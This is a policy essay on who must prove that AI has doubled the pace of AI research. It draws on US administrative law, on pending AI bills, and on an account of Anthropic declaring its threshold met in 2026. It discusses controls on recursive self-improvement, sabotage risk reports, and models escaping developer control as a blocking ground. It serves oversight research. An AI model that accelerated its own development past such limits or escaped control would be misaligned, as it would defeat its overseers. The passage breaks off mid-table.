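The burden of proof alone did not cause the war. The American government had its own reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein, and it told the public that it had positive evidence of weapons. But the burden made it easier to present missing records as proof of guilt. Continuing inspections in response to the same doubt would have cost far less than an invasion and, if mistaken, would have been much easier to correct.

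### Interim duties and better tests

The Iraqi case supports attaching separate, lighter consequences to an indeterminate finding. The certifier could require logging, an outside review and a better study, and reserve delays or halts for crossings it has ruled in or at least found sufficiently probable. The sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 served as an interim duty of this kind.

Interim duties solve the problem of harsh consequences, but developers still have some incentive to measure badly. Suppose a developer loses nothing if the certifier rules a crossing out, 5 units from duties such as extra logging if the finding is indeterminate, and 60 if the certifier rules a crossing in. With measurements as noisy as METR's, the developer at 2.5 can expect to lose about 27 units. With twice the noise it can expect to lose about 14, because an indeterminate finding is more likely.

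One remedy comes from clinical trials, whose planners calculate beforehand how likely a trial is to detect what they are looking for. A certifier could require a study with at least an 80 percent chance of clearing a developer whose true factor is 1.6. That requires a standard error of about 0.09, a little over half of METR's, which would take roughly three times as many independent measurements. If the result of such a study is still unclear, only the interim duties apply. If the developer runs a weaker study without a good excuse, the duties become heavier. The certifier would then be penalising only uncertainty that the developer could have reduced.

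Getting three times as many independent measurements from benchmarks alone may be hard, for the same reason that a sixfold improvement is hard to get. The developer would need other kinds of evidence, such as secret tests by outsiders or direct estimates of algorithmic progress. Until someone shows that this precision is achievable, the certifier should require only the best precision that an independent evaluator has achieved with full access.

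### Expiry dates

Temporary measures tend to last when nobody has set an end date. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and might remove them. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the company was applying ASL-3 to every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, while acknowledging significant uncertainty about the real risk that Opus 4 posed. Opus 4 had become the reference point for other models while its own status was unresolved. This probably did little harm, since the protections were affordable, but a delay that became permanent in the same way would be much more serious.

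A certifier could prevent this by making an indeterminate finding expire after, say, six months. Expiry would have no effect if the certifier could renew the finding on the same evidence, so renewal should require stronger evidence. For example, the first finding might require a probability of at least 0.25 and a renewal at least 0.5. If the probability stayed at 0.4, the interim duties would end after six months. To stop developers from waiting for the finding to expire, it should expire only if the developer has completed the required study.

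Expiry suits findings about acceleration better than findings about substitution. The pace of progress can fall if chips become scarce or researchers exhaust the easy ideas, so a finding about acceleration gets less reliable with age. A model that can replace a company's researchers will still have that ability after six months, so if the certifier has established that the company crossed the threshold by substitution, the declaration should last as long as the company keeps the model.

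### A standard for withdrawing a declaration

Even a well-supported declaration may turn out to be wrong or stop being true. In its announcement about Opus 4, Anthropic said it could remove the protections if it concluded the model had not passed the threshold, but did not specify how sure it had to be. Without a stated standard, a developer can press to have the declaration withdrawn after every favourable result, and a cautious certifier can refuse indefinitely.

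Using the same threshold for declaring and withdrawing would make the certifier reverse its decisions too often. Suppose it declares a crossing whenever the measured factor is above 2 and withdraws the declaration whenever it is below 2. If a developer's true factor stays at exactly 2, each new assessment is equally likely to come out above or below 2. The developer might have to build up its safeguards, dismantle them and rebuild them with no change in its research.

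A certifier could avoid this problem by declaring a crossing when the measured value is above 2 but withdrawing it only when the value falls below 1.6, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. With measurements as noisy as METR's, a developer that stayed at 2 would have an 8 percent chance of a mistaken withdrawal at each assessment. One that had slowed to 1.3 would have a 90 percent chance of having the declaration withdrawn. For a developer at 1.6, the chance of withdrawal would be 50 percent each time, so a false declaration would usually last for one or two further assessments.

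A gap of this size is reasonable for logging and security, where keeping the safeguards too long does little damage. Each extra month of a delay costs the developer much more, so the gap should be narrower for delays, or the delay should end on a fixed date unless the certifier makes a new finding.

When the certifier declares a threshold crossed, it should also decide how it will measure a slowdown. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how fast research would go without AI, and that becomes harder to estimate as fewer researchers work without it. If the certifier waits until a developer asks it to withdraw the declaration, both sides will already know which estimate favours them.

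## The standard a government finding would have to meet

A US government agency has much less freedom to choose how to treat doubt than a developer that certifies its own threshold. The agency has to follow whatever standard and burden of proof Congress wrote into the statute, or the general rules of administrative law if Congress wrote none, and a company can challenge the result in court.

### The default in a formal hearing

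In 1971 the Securities and Exchange Commission began disciplinary proceedings against Charles Steadman, who ran several mutual funds. It found that he had committed fraud and permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. Steadman argued that such a severe penalty, based on circumstantial evidence of his intent, required clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, requires "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" for an order made after a formal hearing, and the Court read this as the preponderance standard.

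In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court raised the standard of proof because a wrongly committed person loses so much. It did not weigh the stakes that way in *Steadman* because it concluded that Congress had already chosen the standard. An agency that was 51 percent sure that an AI developer had crossed a threshold could therefore order the developer to halt after a formal hearing. If the harm from a mistaken halt justifies requiring 80 percent, Congress has to write that into the law.

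The same Act puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order, unless another statute provides otherwise. The Labor Department used to rule for workers claiming certain disability benefits when the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down this rule because the claimants were asking for the order and so had to persuade the department. An agency that wanted evenly balanced evidence to count against an AI developer would have the same problem, since only Congress could move the burden.

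These rules apply when a statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing. Agencies make most decisions less formally, and might issue emergency orders that way. The Act sets no standard of proof for informal decisions. Courts usually check only that the agency was not "arbitrary" or "capricious", meaning that it considered the important evidence and gave rational reasons.

Even after a formal hearing, a court normally asks whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's conclusion, rather than deciding the facts afresh. If an agency puts the probability of a crossing at 0.55 and the judge would have said 0.45, the judge should usually uphold the finding.

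### Lead in petrol and the meaning of "will endanger"

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead was known to be poisonous, but people also absorbed it from food, water and paint, and nobody could show how much harm car exhaust did on its own. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued along with other companies.

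A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the rules as arbitrary, according to ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), a summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*. The full court upheld them the following year by five votes to four. The judges disagreed mostly about what the EPA had to prove. The panel read "will endanger" to require proof of actual harm. The majority held in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) that an agency can establish a danger before anyone has been hurt.

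ELR summarises the majority's definition of danger as the size of the risk multiplied by the size of the harm, "within reasonable limits". That qualifier presumably stops a tiny chance of an enormous loss from justifying any regulation at all. The cut-off formula is based on the same reasoning as the majority's definition.

The court also held that the EPA could rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" instead of one decisive study, because more evidence of this kind makes the conclusion more likely to be right. The EPA had clinical experiments, surveys of lead in people's blood and studies of lead in dust, which could go wrong in different ways. Benchmark trends are less independent of each other because they are based on largely the same AI models.

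In 1977 Congress changed the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which made the court's precautionary reading explicit. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. This decline was far better evidence than the EPA had in 1973, and it happened partly because the agency acted before it had such evidence.

### The Benzene case and significant risk

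In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little direct evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. OSHA relied on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. Unless someone could show that a level was safe, it assumed that none was and set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

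The Supreme Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. No opinion won a majority, but agencies and courts have since treated Justice John Paul Stevens's as the governing one. Stevens reasoned that because the statute authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, OSHA had to find that existing exposures posed a significant risk before it could regulate. OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, and could not make industry prove that there was none.

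Under this test, OSHA had to be more than 50 percent sure that a significant risk existed, but the chance of harm could itself be far below 50 percent. Stevens thought a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. He also allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions and did not require anything close to scientific certainty.

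The same distinction could decide a case about AI research. Suppose Congress lets an agency act on a "significant risk" that AI has doubled the pace of research, and the agency treats 10 percent as significant. If the evidence supports a probability of 40 percent, the agency could show that the risk is significant but not, by a preponderance, that the doubling has happened.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that science could not yet provide the estimates Stevens wanted, so workers would bear the risk in the meantime. OSHA met the burden in 1987, nine years after its first rule, when it restored the limit of 1 part per million. It had estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers. An AI threshold would be useless if an agency needed close to nine years to gather its evidence.

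### How a few words set the standard and the burden

Congress can set different standards within one law by changing a verb. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA can restrict a chemical if it finds that the chemical "presents" an unreasonable risk. It can require a company to test the chemical if it finds that the chemical "may present" such a risk. The D.C. Circuit held in 1988 that "may present" requires only a more-than-theoretical basis for suspicion. The lower standard for testing is sensible because a mistaken test does much less harm than a mistaken ban and can settle whether the chemical presents the risk.

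Other wording changes who bears the burden of proof. A pesticide maker must show that its product meets the legal safety standard, both before and after the product goes on sale. In 1975 the EPA suspended most uses of the pesticides chlordane and heptachlor, relying heavily on disputed tests in rodents. The manufacturer had to show that the chemicals were safe enough to keep selling during the proceedings, so the EPA did not have to prove that they caused cancer in people.

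| Wording | Who has to persuade the decider | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| "Has crossed the threshold" | Agency | No duty |
| "Presents a significant risk of crossing" | Agency, but only about the risk | Often a duty, because the risk can be well below 50 percent |
| "May have crossed the threshold" | Agency, but only that it has grounds for suspicion | Usually a duty |
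| "Unless shown not to have crossed" | Developer | A duty |

Judges now have the last word on what such phrases mean, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. This is a particular problem for research automation because lead and benzene harm people directly, but doubling the pace of research only makes other dangers arrive sooner. If a statute mentions only "danger," a developer could argue that faster research isn't one. Congress could avoid that argument by naming acceleration in the statute.

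### What the federal proposals would require

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill in October, and Amodei outlined his own legislation in November. The next table shows where the burden of proof would probably fall, assuming the general defaults apply unless the final text sets another rule.

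| Proposal | Who has to persuade the decider | What they have to show | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: suspension | Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | The model stays in use |
| MONITOR Act: approval | Developer | The model qualifies for approval | The developer can't release it |
| SAFE AI Act: emergency order | Commerce Department | The model poses a "serious and immediate danger" | The model stays in use |
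| SAFE AI Act: limits on growth | Commerce Department | The developer exceeded its limit | No violation |
| Anthropic's draft: blocking order | Commerce Department, in court | A large and imminent risk | The model stays in use |
| Amodei's outline: 60-to-90-day wait | Nobody has to prove danger | The new model is much stronger | The wait ends on schedule |

The FRONTIER Act requires different kinds of proof for reporting and for suspension. Under the July version, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it, a developer owes transparency and incident reports once it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Like the EU's compute presumption, this trigger requires no judgment about danger. To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to make a case against that model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the order could cover models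 used only inside the company, which is where research automation happens. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards that a developer could fail, so doubt would favour the developer.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the opposite default, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The general rule puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order, and a licence applicant is asking for one, so the developer would bear the burden, presumably by a preponderance of the evidence if there is a formal hearing. If the law treated a model as approved whenever the regulator missed its deadline, as American law treated new drugs before 1962, an overworked regulator would let doubtful models through. Approval before release would also do little about research automation if "release" excluded internal use, since a company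 could use its best model to build the next one without asking for approval.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should be able to show they have done their homework. This suggests that developers bear the burden of proof, but the Secretary's power to block suggests that the government does. If the tests are inconclusive, the result depends on whether the developer must wait for a pass or can deploy until the Secretary stops it, which the final text should specify.

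The same press release uses the phrase "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that this is a judgment, not a measurement. Some vagueness is useful in an emergency, because nobody can list every possible disaster in advance. But "immediate" is a poor fit for research acceleration. If the pace of research doubled, a catastrophe might follow a year later, and the faster research would already have happened by the time the danger was immediate.

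The most important part of the SAFE AI Act for research automation is the power to set limits in advance. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, could require developers to "specify" and "adhere to" bounds on how fast capabilities grow. It could also limit the inputs to development and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

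Such limits are easier to enforce than a threshold, because the government would not have to prove that AI caused the acceleration. Suppose a developer is limited to 1.5 times its earlier pace and is measured at 1.9 times, with the same uncertainty as METR's benchmark estimate. The same bell curve as before gives a probability of about 93 percent that the true pace exceeds 1.5, compared with 37 percent that it exceeds 2. The government could then prove a violation even by clear and convincing evidence. If the estimate were 1.4, as METR found when it included all developers' models, the probability of exceeding 1.5 would be only about 33 percent, so the rule would have to specify in advance which models count. A limit on an input such as training compute would need hardly any statistical argument.

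The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to.

Any agency with the burden of proof would also need its own evidence. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking could give an agency a baseline before a dispute begins, though it would not set a standard of proof or amount to a finding that a threshold had been crossed.

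### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Proof that research had doubled in speed would not be enough to block a model, although the draft has other provisions on automated research.

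Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Suppose the department puts the probability of the required risk at 0.6 and the judge puts it at 0.45. Under ordinary review, the judge would probably uphold an order, but under the draft bill, the department would lose if the court applied a preponderance standard.

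The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. In the cut-off formula, this means the judge must count the harm of a false positive but need not count the harm of a false negative. A sensible judge would probably consider both, since the department must prove a serious risk to win, but the instruction still raises the required confidence.

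One reasonable argument for a strong judicial check is that a government that can halt a company on weak evidence can also use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly because the administration had already targeted it. But the law could let an emergency order take effect briefly while a court considers it. Requiring the government to win in court first protects the company from a mistaken order but puts the public at risk if the delay turns out to be a mistake. After the criticism, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other objections.

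Amodei's outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. The government would presumably bear the burden of proof for blocking training, so the training would continue if the evidence were inconclusive.

The wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days would apply before a much stronger model helped to build the next one, whether or not anyone had shown that the stronger model was dangerous. This avoids most of the problems of proving an acceleration factor, because the certifier only has to compare two models. To prevent biocreep, the law should require the certifier to compare each new model with the last one that went through a wait. The government still bears the burden of proof, but the wait gives it time to gather evidence. When the wait ends, the model can be used to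 build the next one even if the tests were inconclusive, unless the government has enough evidence to use its blocking power.

### California and New York

Existing state laws mostly do not specify who must prove that a threshold has been crossed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

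California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the thresholds. The attorney general can seek civil penalties if a developer breaks the law, for example by failing to follow its framework. The state would have to prove the violation, ordinarily by a preponderance of the evidence, but would not have to prove that a model had crossed a threshold.

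SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer denied that its research had doubled in speed, the state would first have to show that the denial concerned catastrophic risk and was materially false or misleading. With evidence as noisy as METR's, the developer could plausibly reply that the denial was reasonable at the time. Inconclusive evidence therefore protects the developer, although a law like this discourages it from sounding more certain than it is.

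The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, banned deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Lawmakers dropped the ban when they amended the law to resemble California's, so the state now enforces duties to publish and report without having to make a finding about how dangerous a model is.

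California may go further. Bureau of AI reports that the state's November recommendations include the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. If lawmakers adopted the cap, they would have to decide who must prove that a developer has exceeded it, which SB 53 does not cover.

### One clause, drafted two ways

Suppose Congress wants an outside review of any developer that has used AI to at least double the speed of its research. It could write the requirement in either of these ways.

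*Version A: The Secretary shall order an outside review if the Secretary finds, by a preponderance of the evidence, that AI has at least doubled the pace of the developer's progress.*

*Version B: The developer shall undergo an outside review unless it shows, by a preponderance of the evidence, that AI has not doubled the pace of its progress.*

Both go to the same official with the same evidence. The developer's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. An outside evaluator who has seen the developer's internal records thinks the pace has about doubled, but the developer has withheld them from the official. The developer argues that part of the rise came from a one-off improvement in training.

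| Official's conclusion about the probability of a doubling | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No review | No review |
| 0.4 | No review | No review |
| Somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with no good reason to choose a figure | No review | Review |
| 0.7 | Review | Review |

The two versions differ only in the third row, but that row could easily apply when an official can't see the developer's internal records. Under Version A, the developer then avoids the review by keeping the records private, while under Version B it has to produce them or accept the review. If its true pace is well below double, producing the records will probably clear it.

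If an official puts the probability of a doubling at 0.4, neither version leads to a review, even though a review is inexpensive and might find something important. Congress could change this without shifting the burden of proof by replacing "has at least doubled" in Version A with "may have at least doubled". An official at 0.4 would then have ample grounds to order a review, and one at 0.2 probably would too. The agency would still have to explain its suspicion, which would give the developer something specific to rebut. For a review, this seems better than Version B, which would make even a developer with no sign of acceleration prove its case. For a halt to development, "may have" would be too weak, and Congress should require the agency to prove the doubling itself by clear and convincing evidence.

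The choice of version would matter more on appeal, because a court would ordinarily uphold the official's decision if the evidence could reasonably support either conclusion. Under Version A, an official who remained unsure would decline to require the review, and a public interest group would struggle to overturn that decision even if the law let it sue. Under Version B, the same official would require the review, and the developer would have to convince the court that no reasonable official could have remained unsure.

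## How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met in November 2026

No statute governed Anthropic's decision in 2026. The company wrote the threshold, held the evidence and decided whether the threshold had been met. Its policy specifies no confidence level, so readers have to infer from the wording how much proof the company required at each step. Between August and November, Anthropic went from denying that it had met the threshold to declaring that it had, although estimates of its current pace hardly changed. One indicator in the August report implied a factor of 1.97, and METR's November estimate was about 2.

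### The August denial

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models as of July 15, including "Model 2", an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, Anthropic's best public model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release Model 2.

Anthropic had fairly good evidence that its models could not replace its research staff. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, a test in which a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to substitute for its researchers would score about 85 percent. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8. The 85 percent mark is a judgment, but it would have to be about 22 points too high to change the result.

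The evidence on acceleration was much closer. Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain and gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low.

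Someone who read only the public version would probably think Anthropic had ruled out a doubling. The private version supports the weaker claim that a doubling was less likely than not. So the company seems to have applied something like a preponderance standard to the pace it had observed, then reported the result in language that suits a much higher standard. It was still entitled to withhold a declaration on this evidence, because its policy requires it to "observe or expect" the doubling itself, even though the link between the doubling and automation need only be plausible.

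Anthropic's private description allows a rough estimate of the probability that the true factor exceeded 2. Suppose Anthropic's estimate was 1.97, with the same error as METR's later benchmark estimate. If the true factor was equally likely to be above or below 1.97, the probability that it exceeded 2 was 0.46. But Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. If it saw a 40 percent chance that the true factor was above 1.97, the probability falls to 0.36, and if it saw only a 25 percent chance, to 0.22.

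The denial is harder to reconcile with the word "expect", which had been in the policy since April. A factor of 1.97 needs to rise only 1.5 percent to reach 2, so anyone who accepted that figure and thought AI's contribution was still growing would have expected a doubling soon. Anthropic could reasonably have denied this if it thought the true factor was well below 1.97, if it foresaw little further growth, or if it took "expect" to require more than a forecast barely above 2.

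Anthropic also had a reason not to treat an acceleration factor of 2 as especially alarming. Mowshowitz quotes its description of the threshold as a "potential early warning". The danger it considers most relevant to its decisions is a feedback loop that multiplies the effective scale of AI by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. At the ninefold yearly gain used as an example in its policy, a thousandfold gain corresponds to an acceleration factor of about 3.1 (the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of 9), so a developer that crosses the threshold at 2 is still some way short of that. The threshold's role as an early warning is a reason for a lower standard of proof, because a warning is of little use if it comes only after there is strong evidence.

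### What METR made of the private version

METR, which had calculated the figure of 1.97 from the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. It said the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

These views are compatible, because someone who puts the probability of a crossing at 0.3 or 0.4 can call it plausible and still think it less likely than not. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed more about how to describe the situation in July than about the facts.

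METR published its review, which estimated a speed-up of 1.9, on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered. In the meantime, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.5 or more in the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. The 1.5 was only a lower limit and METR's estimate added newer internal models, so these figures don't show that the speed-up rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks.

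Anthropic's leaders meanwhile expressed more concern than the company did in its formal finding. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that on September 12, while METR was still at work, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with much of METR's assessment after its release. He thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found the effect hard to quantify. His office gives final approval to the risk reports, so his uncertainty matters more than most employees'.

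### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced its change of position in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, rather than in a risk report. A prospectus has to warn investors about material risks, including ones that may never happen, and a company can be sued for leaving them out. A company can therefore more easily write that something "may" happen in a prospectus than in a safety report, where the word might lead to questions about what the company is doing.

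In the first version, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". This warning was about measurement and did not state whether such an acceleration had occurred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same filing as saying that AI that builds better AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that without it the company would lose to its rivals. A company with that plan presumably expects its research to speed up a great deal at some point, but Anthropic had not told investors when.

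Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2, acknowledging that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards. American courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical once it has happened, which may explain the change. The company also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This wording requires very little proof, much like "may present" in chemicals law, which requires only a reasonable basis for suspicion.

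In the second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic declared that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. It did not state a level of confidence for this expectation. The amendment also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

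METR's two documents came out between the amendments, so they may have prompted the declaration. But Anthropic had written "may imminently meet" three days before METR published, and it already knew the evidence because it had supplied it to METR. Public pressure could also have mattered, and the order of events doesn't show which of these mattered most.

### One model and a whole company

On November 9, the day before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which appears to contradict the declaration. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers.

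The card and the prospectus can both be true, because the card concerns one existing model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 40 percent chance that its pace had already doubled and a 70 percent chance that it would double with the next models. By a preponderance of the evidence, it could say on November 9 that it had not observed a doubling and on November 10 that it expected one, without any new evidence in between.

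The card is still somewhat awkward, because it is unclear what it would mean for Mythos 5.2 alone to double the pace of progress. A model can be tested to see whether it could do a researcher's job, but the pace of progress depends on a series of models and on everything else the company does. The forecasting service FutureSearch notes that Anthropic has increasingly treated research acceleration as a matter for the company as a whole, which makes more sense.

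The distinction may also affect whether the declaration triggers external review. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report if the company concludes that *a model* has crossed the threshold. The November declaration names no model, so under a literal reading of the policy it might not trigger the review. That would be odd, since a finding based on unpublished forecasts needs outside review more than one based on test scores does. Anthropic could remove the doubt by saying that the requirement applies.

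### What proof by expectation requires

Anthropic had a good reason to rely on a forecast. It told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and a company that waits for such evidence will put safeguards in place too late.

To assess a finding of this kind, outsiders need the forecast, its likely error, and its horizon, the date by which the company expects the doubling. The horizon matters most here because the policy does not set one. The following example uses invented growth figures. The factor starts at METR's 1.9 and grows by 10 percent every three months. The growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.08 per quarter on the logarithmic scale, which is combined with METR's measurement error.

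| Months ahead | Central forecast | Probability of a factor above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0.82 |

A forecaster with these beliefs would find, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the threshold is not met today but will be met three months from now. A forecaster who required 75 percent confidence would have to look more than six months ahead to find it met. The certifier can get almost any answer by choosing the horizon after seeing the forecast, so the policy should set the horizon beforehand.

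The size of the forecast error also affects the probability. If the factor were expected to stay at 1.9, the probability of exceeding 2 would still rise from 0.37 to 0.44 over the year because the forecast becomes less precise. Imprecision alone can't push the probability past one half, so it can't cause the threshold to be met under a preponderance standard. But under a cut-off of 0.4, a company could meet its threshold just because its forecasts had become less precise.

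Anthropic published none of the three. METR saw forecasts of metrics for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". For the forecasts, readers don't have METR's judgment to rely on, because its published estimate concerns the past year.

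Some of this secrecy is defensible, because competitors could learn something from the scores Anthropic expects its next model to reach. But they would learn very little from a sentence such as "we think it at least 70 percent likely that our pace will have doubled by next May". Anthropic could publish a statement like that and deposit the full forecast with METR, which could later report how accurate the forecast was.

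A record of Anthropic's past forecasts would help a great deal, and the little that is public suggests it has tended to be late. It admitted to missing an acceleration until afterwards. That is a single miss, but if its forecasts have generally been too low, its forecast of a doubling deserves more trust than the stated error would suggest. The forecast also has no date, so nobody will ever be able to say that the November finding was wrong. If the next few models showed a factor of 1.6, Anthropic could reply that it had meant later models.

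### Whether the threshold was already behind it

On November 6, four days before Anthropic's declaration, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold, based on comparing METR's findings with the policy's wording. METR thought capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, which fits the doubling the policy requires. It also thought AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing acceleration, while the policy requires only that this be plausible. Cotra expects each improvement in AI to speed up the researchers who make the next one.

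Her argument about the cause is strong, since "probably most" easily satisfies "plausibly a substantial part". Her argument about the doubling is weaker if it rests on observation alone. An estimate of "about twice" is right at the threshold, which is a tie under the preponderance standard. The estimate also compares Anthropic's pace only with its past pace, while the policy requires a doubling over the pace expected today without AI as well. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, as METR guessed, the current pace would be only about 1.6 times that second baseline. But Cotra's reading does not require an observed doubling. If a company working at 1.9 or 2 times its past pace expects AI's contribution to keep growing, it expects a doubling over both baselines before long. On that basis she was right, and Anthropic agreed with her within the week.

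Anthropic had a reasonable case for waiting. dprkay's alternative fit, with a single jump at Mythos and a slope of 1.63 afterwards, matches the benchmark scores quite well, and Anthropic itself believed that AI had not caused the jump. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much of the speed-up came from AI. That disagreement might well make a company hesitate to announce that automation had doubled its pace.

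Further acceleration is also less certain than Cotra's extrapolation suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, but he is less sure about the second because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A doubling without an obvious bottleneck counts against the view that compute limits progress from the start, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, so progress could slow unless training compute keeps growing.

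These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic had observed a doubling by July, or even by October. They are much weaker reasons to delay a declaration, because a declaration starts the logging and the outside review. Davidson has doubts about runaway acceleration, but he has also shifted strongly towards thinking that AI will soon fully automate AI research. Someone with his views should want the logging and review to start early.

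In November Anthropic declared its threshold met when it could have kept arguing about whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1. This was better than Mowshowitz had predicted in August. He expected that if a frontier developer technically crossed one of its thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, it would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event.

### The August decision under four rules

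The table shows how much difference a stated standard would have made by applying four rules to the August evidence, using the two probabilities calculated earlier. Both calculations treat the company's estimate as an estimate of the quantity in its threshold and leave out expected growth.

| Rule | Probability of 0.36 | Probability of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Not met | Not met |
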